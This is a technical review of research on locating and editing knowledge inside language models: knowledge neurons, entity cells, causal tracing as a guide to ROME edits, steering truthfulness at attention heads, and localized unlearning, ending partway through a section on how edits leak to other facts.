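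A "super weight" is an individual weight that cripples a model when set to zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing the known super weights severely damages two OLMo models, while removing the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B-it is harmless. Size alone doesn't identify super weights, so finding them requires looking for the unusually large activations they produce. A search for selective units would overlook them, so someone who changes a whole weight matrix to reach one selective neuron could alter a super weight without knowing it.

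## Can a single neuron control a fact, an entity or a preference in a language model?

People editing a language model usually want a narrower change than lowering accuracy on a class of images. They might want it to give one new answer, forget one person or drop one habit. Researchers have searched for single neurons, or small groups of neurons, that control a particular fact, entity or preference.

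### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They gave each feed-forward neuron an attribution score by raising its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value w and adding up the changes in the probability P of the right answer:

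score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation. If nothing else changes, the score equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in the right answer's probability if the neuron were silent. The score therefore measures the neuron's effect on the answer rather than which inputs activate it.

A neuron can score highly on one sentence because it handles grammar or a particular word. To filter out such neurons, the researchers worded each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most wordings. This left about four neurons per fact.

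Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Some fall was expected, because the method picks neurons whose removal lowers the probability. A comparison with the most active neurons is more informative, since silencing those lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent.

The knowledge neurons were also selective. They were much more active on web sentences that named both the subject and the answer than on those that named only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin the capital, but weakly to one calling it the most iconic destination in Ireland.

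But many of these neurons were not specific to one fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. The neurons are therefore better suited to erasing a whole kind of fact than a single one. Dai and colleagues set to zero the value vectors of the neurons that recurred most often among facts about birthplaces. BERT's perplexity roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by 1 per cent on other kinds of fact. Erasing places of work affected other facts more, raising perplexity by 141 per cent on places of work and by 10 per cent on other kinds of fact.

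To rewrite a single fact in BERT, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" first discarded neurons shared by many facts of the same kind. It then subtracted the old answer's word embedding from the value vectors of the remaining neurons and added the new answer's. The edit changed BERT's answer in 48.5 per cent of cases but produced the intended answer in only 34.4 per cent. The same change to random neurons never produced the intended answer.

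### Shifted probabilities, unchanged answers

The same method finds neurons for grammar. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the choice between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") words. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. Silencing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used these words.

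It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it usually comes before a plural. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge.

The small effect on answers is a practical problem for anyone editing a model, whatever the patterns are called. Silencing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a comparison of editing methods by Yao and colleagues, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the new answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

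A large relative change in an answer's probability often leaves the model's top answer unchanged. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and the next most likely answer has 0.10. If the right answer's probability falls by 29 per cent, to about 0.43, it is still well ahead.

### One fact, several wordings

Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact depend on the same neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers identified the neurons for each wording of a fact and calculated the share that appeared for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if this share was below a threshold.

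In Llama 3 8B, 77 per cent of facts were inconsistent according to all three attribution methods tested, compared with 55 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 42 per cent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the overlap between wordings was small even for consistent facts. In Llama 3 8B, about 3 per cent of the neurons for an inconsistent fact, and less than 20 per cent of those for a consistent fact, appeared for more than one wording.

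The attribution methods might be noisy, so Chen and colleagues also tried to erase the facts by setting either the neurons for one wording or those for every wording to zero. The table gives their results for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B. The first three columns are scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
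|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| For every wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording of a fact barely affected the model's recall of that fact in other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings affected recall in more of them, but it also disturbed unrelated facts and made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

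Chen and colleagues suggest that these neurons are associated with a question rather than a fact, and that attention layers help determine which neurons the model uses for each question. Accounting for the overlap between wordings when choosing neurons improved erasure in Llama 3 8B by 8 and 9 per cent over two simpler methods.

Others have responded by choosing neurons more precisely. The 2025 paper on the editing method FiNE argues that methods that rewrite a layer's weight matrix are too sensitive to the subject of a fact and not sensitive enough to the relation. An edit to a person's employer might then also change the model's answer about their birthplace. FiNE instead modifies individual feed-forward neurons chosen for each fact. The paper reports that this disturbs other facts less and that edits succeed at least as often. This supports making smaller edits, but not relying on one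 neuron, since FiNE changes several.

### Neurons for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that represent an entity, such as a person, city or film, rather than a fact about it. They kept the entity the same and varied the topic, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They call the neurons they found entity cells, after the grandmother cell.

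For each prompt, they measured every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the entity's name. They expressed its activation as z, the number of standard deviations from its average on 399 general prompts, and gave the neuron a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly and by a similar amount to each prompt about the entity. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model became the candidate cell.

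The score has two weaknesses. The researchers used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron that responds weakly can score well if its two responses happen to be similar. A neuron with z-values of 2.0 and 2.1 scores 84, while one with values of 10 and 12 scores 121. The score also does not compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that responded equally to every city could come first for Paris. Because the score measures only consistency, the interventions have to test whether the neuron is specific to one entity.

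Yona and colleagues searched seven models for neurons that correspond to 200 popular entities, and obtained the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, 99 per cent of the candidate neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron, and "Paris" in several languages led to another, so these neurons do not depend on one exact spelling.

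To test whether a cell matters, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial loss for the entity without general damage to the model.

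Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But multiplying a cell's activation by −3 makes it add the opposite of its usual vector at three times the usual strength, which could disrupt recall even if the model didn't need the cell. Setting the activation to zero would only remove the cell's contribution, so it would be a better test of necessity.

The second experiment tested whether activating one neuron is enough to make the model recall an entity that the prompt does not name. The researchers replaced the entity's name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the model's internal state at X to an average over many entities, then set one neuron to a value based on its usual response to the entity. They counted the model as correct if the first token of the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens.

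They tried this only with the 131 cells that had passed the first test and the 109 of 262 questions that the model answered correctly when given the name. Activating the right cell produced a correct answer to 63.3 per cent of these questions. The average state, alone or with another entity's cell activated, did so for 1.8 per cent. In a related test, activating up to five cells instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 74 to 75, out of 131.

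The low score for the wrong cells is good evidence that the right ones carry information about particular entities. But the 63.3 per cent probably overestimates what an editor could expect, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the cell's usual difference from the average, and reported the best one.

The results were also much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed each test. The second test allowed up to five neurons.

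| Model | Passed suppression test | Also passed activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, suppressing one entity's cell also reduced recall of the control entity. Even within the Qwen family, the evidence was weaker for the newer Qwen3-8B than for Qwen2.5-7B.

The cells can survive further training. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. This suggests that an editor would not have to search for the cells again after such training, but it does not show that an edit made before the training would survive it.

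### When two entities share a cell

The full list of cells in Qwen2.5-7B contains three pairs of entities that share a cell: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The Madrid cell passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so an editor who suppressed it to make the model forget the city would probably also damage the model's recall of the club. The same is true of Japan and the Empire of Japan. A check on an unrelated entity, like the check on Trump after suppressing Obama's cell, would not reveal this damage.

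By contrast, the cell that Troy shares with Helen of Troy passed the test for the city but not for Helen, so a shared cell need not matter equally to both entities. Someone trying to remove Helen by editing her top cell would be more likely to remove Troy.

The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the last token of the name. The shared cells may therefore respond partly to "Japan", "Troy" or "Madrid" as words. The last word alone can't explain which cells an entity has, because Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word but have different cells.

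Less famous entities may share many more neurons. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has almost 19,000 feed-forward neurons, so the first six layers have about 114,000. If the model stores information about more people, places and works than that, they cannot all have their own neuron in those layers.

### Forgetting a person or changing one fact

Suppressing the neuron for Obama disrupts many facts about him at once. That might be useful for stopping a model from discussing a person, but not for correcting the name of that person's spouse.

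The difference follows from how a neuron works. Suppose later layers read the spouse from the residual stream along a direction s and the birthplace along a direction b. A neuron with value vector v and activation a contributes a(s·v) to the first and a(b·v) to the second. Changing the activation scales both contributions by the same factor, so if both are nonzero, it can't change the spouse alone. An editor could instead add a vector δ for which s·δ is large and b·δ is zero.

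Yona and colleagues tried something similar in one case. They optimised a vector to make the model name someone else as Obama's wife when completing four sentences, with a penalty for changing six other facts, including his birthplace and party. They added this vector to the model's activations in the layer that contained Obama's cell. They used the cell to help choose where to intervene, but the new fact came from the vector, which could use every dimension of the activation. We also cannot tell from one example how often this would work, or how it would affect facts outside the list of six.

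Shared cells would again be a problem if such a change were made permanent. If an editor added δ to the value vector of Japan's cell, the change would also apply whenever a mention of the Empire of Japan activated that cell.

### The number 17

A preference may look easier to change than a fact, because the new answer does not have to be consistent with anything else the model has learned. When a user asks for a number between 1 and 30, every whole number in the range is valid, but Qwen3-4B strongly favours 17. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, searched for single neurons that influence this choice.

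They searched the last quarter of the model's layers for a neuron whose removal made 17 much more common when the range was 1 to 40, but left the most common answers for 1 to 10, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100 unchanged. They then tested the selected neuron on new wordings of the 1-to-40 request. Setting its activation to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2 to 77 per cent across the 16 wordings that met their conditions. The share rose from 0 to 69 per cent in a variant of Qwen3-4B and from 15 to 95 per cent in the larger Qwen3-8B. In separate tests, none of 100 random neurons with similar output weights raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.3 percentage points.

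Removing this neuron makes 17 more common, so it would be wrong to call it a neuron for 17. In ordinary use, its activation is often negative, and the more negative it is, the more the model favours 2 or 3 over 1 as the first digit. When the range is 1 to 40, removing the neuron therefore makes a first digit of 1 more likely, and the rest of the model then favours 17.

This may be why the effect depends so much on the range. In the variant of Qwen3-4B, removing the neuron raised the probability of 17 by 28 percentage points for the range 1 to 35, by 3 points for 1 to 38 and not at all for 1 to 45. In Qwen3-4B itself, it changed the answer for 1 to 20 from 13 to 5. None of the three models met all the criteria that Huang and Liu set in advance, and they found no suitable neuron in two other models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

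Removing the neuron also had side effects on arithmetic in Qwen3-4B. Across 571 problems, it changed the probability of the right answer by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, but the change exceeded 5 points for 3.4 per cent of problems and reached 62 points for one.

### What later layers do with the change

Most of the neuron's effect comes from how later layers respond to it. In two wordings of the 1-to-40 request, Huang and Liu traced the shift in the first digit from 2 to 1. Removing the neuron's own output accounted for about 7 per cent of the shift, and changes in the outputs of the last four feed-forward layers accounted for about 87 per cent. The later layers greatly amplified the effect of the removal instead of compensating for it.

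A second experiment tracked how a smaller change to the same neuron affected later tokens. When the researchers increased the neuron's activation just before the model answered one request for a number between 1 and 30, the reply changed from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with 1, and the researchers stopped intervening before the model processed that digit, so the change in the second digit had to come from information the model had stored while processing the earlier token.

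They traced part of this influence to the attention heads of one later layer. Replacing the output of one head had almost the same immediate effect on the choice between 7 and 5 for the second digit as replacing the outputs of the other 31 together. By the end of the model, the effect of the single head was about 4.5 times as large. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers held the outputs of the last two feed-forward layers fixed. An editor therefore cannot predict the final effect of a change just from what it first adds to the residual stream.

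The switch from 17 to 15 was also an unusual case. This request was chosen because it was the only one in which an earlier set of edits had changed the most likely answer, and the probabilities beforehand were already close, at 60 per cent for 17 and 40 per cent for 15. Only one of twelve new wordings met the conditions for a further test. In that test, the edit shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed 17.

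A neuron that can change a preference may not be the reason the preference normally varies. Qwen3-4B chooses differently when a prompt asks for a random number. Huang and Liu copied the neuron's activation from one kind of prompt into the other, and on average this did not move the answers towards those of the other prompt. Copying the whole residual stream at the same layer moved them about 42 per cent of the way, measured by the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

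### How hard to push

The strength of an intervention can determine whether a neuron seems to control a behaviour. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the model's output from English to Chinese, and one in Llama-3.1-8B that makes it multiply instead of add. If the intervention is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the output becomes repetitive or nonsensical.

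Liu measures a push by g, the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the residual stream at that point. The added vector is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so the cosine of the angle between the new stream and the neuron's direction is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The language and arithmetic switches happen at a cosine of about 0.3, which requires g to be about 0.31. The neuron's added output is then nearly a third as long as everything else in the stream combined, so changing only one neuron can be a large intervention. In the Qwen and Llama models, the model's output collapses when g reaches about 1.4 to 1.7, which leaves room for control. In the Gemma models, it collapses at about 0.31, which leaves little or none.

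Liu used these limits to predict whether 15 further neurons could control a behaviour without causing a collapse, and was right about 11. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 10 correct predictions, so the theory does not yet help much in deciding whether a particular neuron is worth trying.

It is also unclear how best to find such neurons. Liu reports one comparison in which ranking neurons by gradient, an estimate of how the output would respond to a very small change, missed all four known controllers, while comparing activations on contrasting prompts found all four. But in Huang and Liu's search, the number-preference neuron ranked first by gradient and only 31st by contrasting prompts. An editor who used only one method could have missed a neuron that the other would have found.

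Some neurons have a large effect even with smaller changes to their activation. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron was active when the model was about to name a state capital. In most of the examples, scaling its activation to a value between zero and twice its normal level changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

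This neuron contributes to a step that all the questions share, so editing it would be a poor way to change the answer for one state. To do that, the researchers had to intervene on something specific to the question. From 257 neurons that contributed to the answer about Dallas, they picked a small group associated with Texas. When they suppressed this group, the model still named a capital, but of a different state.

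## Does finding where a fact is recalled show where to edit it?

Many editing methods change a whole weight matrix in a feed-forward layer instead of a single neuron, so someone using them has to choose which layer to edit. The usual tool is causal tracing, which measures where a model's activations carry the information it needs to recall a fact. *EngramEdit* (2026) still describes it as the first stage of methods that locate a fact and then edit it. But finding where those activations matter for recall is different from finding where a weight change will produce a good edit.

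### How causal tracing works

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to study GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model in three ways on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations at every token and layer.
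2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here, "The Space Needle"), which usually makes the model lose the right answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but replace the activation at one token and layer with the saved one. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

They repeated the third run for every token and layer. The effect of an activation h is

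P(answer with noise and h restored) − P(answer with noise).

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.46, it would have recovered about half of the probability lost to noise.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected just before the model answers.

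Restoring an activation may help a model recall a fact only because later layers process that activation. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored activations while holding the feed-forward outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, which suggests that these layers affect recall mainly through later feed-forward layers. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not reduce the effect in this way.

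Meng and colleagues inferred that middle feed-forward layers respond to the subject by adding stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. If so, changing the weights of one such layer should change the fact the model recalls. To test this, they designed ROME, which edits one feed-forward matrix, and tried it at many layers and tokens. Edits generalised best to new wordings when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and layer 18 worked best.

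Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation, but it compares averages over many facts. Even if recall depends mostly on the middle layers and edits work best there, the trace of a particular fact may not show where to edit that fact. Niu and colleagues report that many traces of individual facts differ from the average pattern.

### Tracing scores barely predict which edits succeed

Hase and colleagues compared traces and edits one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J already recalled correctly. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit within layers 4 to 9 of this model. The traces of many facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits within layers 4 to 9 still succeeded.

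The researchers applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the default for ROME, this score had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores the tracing effect and the choice of layer explained, separately and together.

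| Information used | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so scores within a layer varied too little for tracing to predict much. Much of the layer's predictive power probably comes from poor results at the last layer. But the high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits by how well they spared similar subjects, which ROME does less well. The results also held for GPT-2 XL, for another set of facts and for a localization method that sets activations to zero.

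Tracing recovers the original answer from a damaged prompt, whereas editing usually replaces that answer with a new one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. For a prompt saying that the Autonomous University of Madrid "is located in", an ordinary edit might change the answer from "Spain" to "Sweden". The new tasks were to make "Spain" less likely, to make "Spain" more likely, to make the model give whatever answer it gives when noise obscures the subject, and to make the model answer "Spain" despite the noise.

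The last task, called fact forcing, has the same input and goal as tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation in success. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing by fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than following the traces. Tracing was no more useful for erasing a fact, although the fact's location would seem to matter most for that task.

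### How an edit can override a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at other layers. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 6 points to the score for "Spain". If an edit at layer 6 adds 10 points to the score for "Sweden", the model will answer "Sweden" even though layers 16 to 20 still raise the score for "Spain". In a real model, later layers may also amplify or counteract the edit.

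On this view, which Hase and colleagues did not test, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store a fact equally well, citing evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, which makes it surprising that edits work at so many layers.

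Tracing can still help with other choices, such as which token to edit. It highlighted the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. It also shows where information travels when the model recalls a fact. But an editor adding new information to an intact prompt does not have to add it at the place where restoring old information best repairs a damaged prompt.

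### Comparing layers in newer models

More recent studies have looked for better ways to choose which layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the weak relationship in more models, and instead chooses layers using gradients for both the old and the new answer.

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of choosing which layer to edit with a variant of ROME. Choosing the feed-forward layer with the most weights sensitive to the edit gave an overall score 3.38 per cent higher than choosing by causal tracing, averaged over several models and four datasets. The gains were largest on tests of whether unrelated answers stayed the same and whether facts that follow from the edit were updated. Because the editor was the same, the difference is fairly direct evidence that location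 matters, but the improvement is small.

The benefit of tracing also depends on the test. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports edits to a model that handles both images and text. Edits succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time in the last three layers, 95.2 per cent in traced layers, and 96.0 per cent in layers chosen separately for each input. Traced layers scored higher than the last three on a finer-grained test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on a finer-grained test of whether edits left other content unchanged (17.4 against 19.8).

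Average tracing effects can match average edit success closely in one model and poorly in another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in later layers that mattered less for recall. Further training can move the layer where tracing effects peak. According to *Moir* (2026), the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 in a Qwen3 model after instruction tuning, so anyone who uses tracing to choose where to edit may have to repeat it for each version of a model.

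### Edits at random attention heads

When editing a component changes a behaviour as intended, researchers often take this as evidence that the model represents that behaviour there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

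Wang and Veitch followed an existing method, which trains a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then steers the model by adding a vector to each selected head's output, based on the difference between the head's average activations for truthful and untruthful answers. They scored the model's replies for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid false statements by saying nothing useful. Steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, and steering the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

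This comparison was biased against the random heads, because the same activations determined both which heads to select and how to steer them. If a head's activations are barely different for truthful and untruthful answers, the average difference is mostly noise and makes a poor steering vector. A different change to that head might still work well.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, by making truthful answers more likely relative to untruthful ones. Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as editing all the heads, but editing random sets often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits were as effective as the edit across all heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. The selected heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice questions, which are scored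 by the probabilities of fixed answers instead of by what the model writes.

An edit restricted to one head could still use information from the other 31 heads in the layer. Each edit multiplies a learned output vector by a strength, and only the output vector was restricted to one head. The strength can depend on every head in the layer. The experiment therefore shows that many heads can deliver the change, but it doesn't show that each of them contains the model's information about truthfulness.

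### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

How strongly a successful edit supports a location depends on how often edits succeed at the wrong locations. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the behaviour is located at a component by

P(success if it is located there) / P(success if it is not).

Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads were responsible for truthfulness, and editing it always worked. Each head would start with about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the right one. If edits also succeed at 5 of every 24 other heads, a success at one head multiplies its odds by 24/5, or 4.8, raising its chance to only about 0.5 per cent. ROME edits in GPT-J succeed at nearly every layer, so the multiplier is close to 1 and a success is almost no evidence of where the fact was.

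A comparison with random locations can help show where a fact is stored only if the researcher searches equally hard for a good edit at each location. When Dai and colleagues rewrote facts in BERT, their edit never produced the intended answer at random neurons. But they applied the same formula everywhere and didn't search for the best change to the random neurons. The comparison therefore supports their choice of neurons for that formula, but it doesn't show that the facts were stored there.

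### Removing knowledge from chosen weights

Location might matter more for removing knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, than for replacing it, because removed knowledge should not come back when the model is asked a different question or trained further. Some unlearning methods change only the weights that seem to store the unwanted information, to try to preserve everything else. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps.

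Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two models to forget a tenth of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors. They used three attribution methods to rank the value vectors of feed-forward neurons by relevance to these authors, and let unlearning change only the top 10 per cent. They then scored how well each model forgot the targeted answers while keeping the rest. Random vectors scored higher than those chosen by any of the three methods in both models, with 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo 2 7B.

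The attribution methods might have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues taught each model the facts about authors that it was supposed to forget, while letting only a random 10 per cent of value vectors change. They then restricted unlearning either to those vectors or to an equally large random set of other vectors. Across four unlearning methods and two models, they found no significant difference between the two (every p-value was above 0.3). With one method in Llama, for example, unlearning scored 0.619 when restricted to the vectors trained on the facts and 0.625 when restricted to the others.

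Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that location did matter. They edited three models of seven to nine billion parameters to change the sport that each model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They used probes to find the feed-forward layers where an athlete's sport first becomes easy to read from the activations, and they interpret these layers as where the model retrieves the sport. For comparison, they also chose components by causal tracing and other methods that measure effects on the final answer. They fine-tuned about the same number of weights in each case.

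Edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new answer over 40 per cent more often than edits elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63 per cent of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from early layers.

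Guo and colleagues explain the difference by separating lookup from extraction. Once the model has looked up an athlete's sport, later components extract it from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. Those components have a large effect on the output, so causal tracing tends to select them. Editing them can change the answer but leave the old sport in the residual stream, so the model can still give it in response to another type of question or after some retraining.

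The advantage of editing the lookup layers depended on the task. When the edit was meant to make the model say that every player of one sport plays golf, most locations performed about equally. On a broader set of facts, edits to the lookup layers again carried over best to new question formats. Retraining failed to recover the old answers at any edit location, so that test could not show which location was better.

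### What explains the disagreement?

Inaccurate localization cannot explain Lee and colleagues' negative result, because in their second experiment they knew which vectors had learned the facts. The most likely explanation is that they tested how well unlearning balanced forgetting and retention, but did not retrain the models to see whether the facts came back. Guo and colleagues found some of their largest differences in that kind of retraining test.

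The localization method also matters. Guo and colleagues found that editing components chosen by causal tracing and similar methods often worked no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' findings. Only editing the lookup layers worked clearly better. Lee and colleagues scattered their planted facts over random value vectors throughout the model, so their experiment did not compare lookup with extraction. The facts also differed, since the models had learned the athletes' sports during their original training rather than having them planted.

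In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in language models and tested whether the facts returned after removal. They trained OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Three existing unlearning methods barely targeted the right weights, scoring between 0.50 and 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

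The researchers compared these methods with an "oracle" that could change only the weights that had learned the unwanted details. After unlearning, they trained the models to answer questions about other people, then tried to extract the forgotten details. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone and driving-licence numbers it did no better than SimNPO, the strongest of the existing methods. The oracle also did less damage elsewhere. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 25 to 31 percentage points, and the oracle by at most 1.5.

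*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports targeting the weights that encode the knowledge. It reports that existing unlearning methods hardly change the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress their use. It also finds that ablating those vectors removes the associated knowledge and makes the model less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

| Study | Known storage location | Random region of equal size | Retraining test | Advantage for the chosen region |
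|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, in one experiment | Yes | No | None |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | On most tests |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | For email addresses, not for numbers |

Boglioni and colleagues did not test a random region of the same size, and the oracle used a different training objective from SimNPO. The oracle's advantage could therefore come partly from that objective or from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. A decisive experiment would apply the same unlearning method to the weights that learned a fact in one copy of the model and to an equally large random set in another, then retrain both copies and compare how easily the fact returns.

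## Why do edits disturb other facts, and do they last?

Even a well-placed edit can change a model's answers about other facts, because the model uses the same neurons and weights for many facts. How far the damage spreads depends on how much the directions representing those facts overlap.

### Five features in two neurons

Suppose a network represents five features with two neurons whose activations can be negative, as in gated neurons. Each feature has a direction in the plane of the two activations, 72 degrees from the next, an arrangement that small networks learned in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Feature 1 lies along neuron 1's axis. The network measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the two activations with the feature's direction. The result is 1 when only that feature is present, at full strength.

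Setting neuron 1 to zero deletes the first coordinate of every feature. What remains of each readout is the square of the second coordinate.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout left after zeroing neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 90% |

The neuron responds about three times as strongly to feature 1 as to features 2 and 5, so a researcher looking only at its strongest positive responses would call it selective for feature 1. That label leaves out features 3 and 4, which drive the neuron negative and lose about 65 per cent of their signal when it is set to zero. Each of them then also gives a higher readout for another feature than for itself. Feature 3, for example, gives 0.35 for itself and 0.56 for feature 2. Setting the neuron to its average instead would not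 help if the five features are equally common, because the average is then zero.

Two neurons are an extreme case. A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, so it can have far more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each pair of features then interferes much less, but there are many more pairs.

### How much a ROME edit leaks

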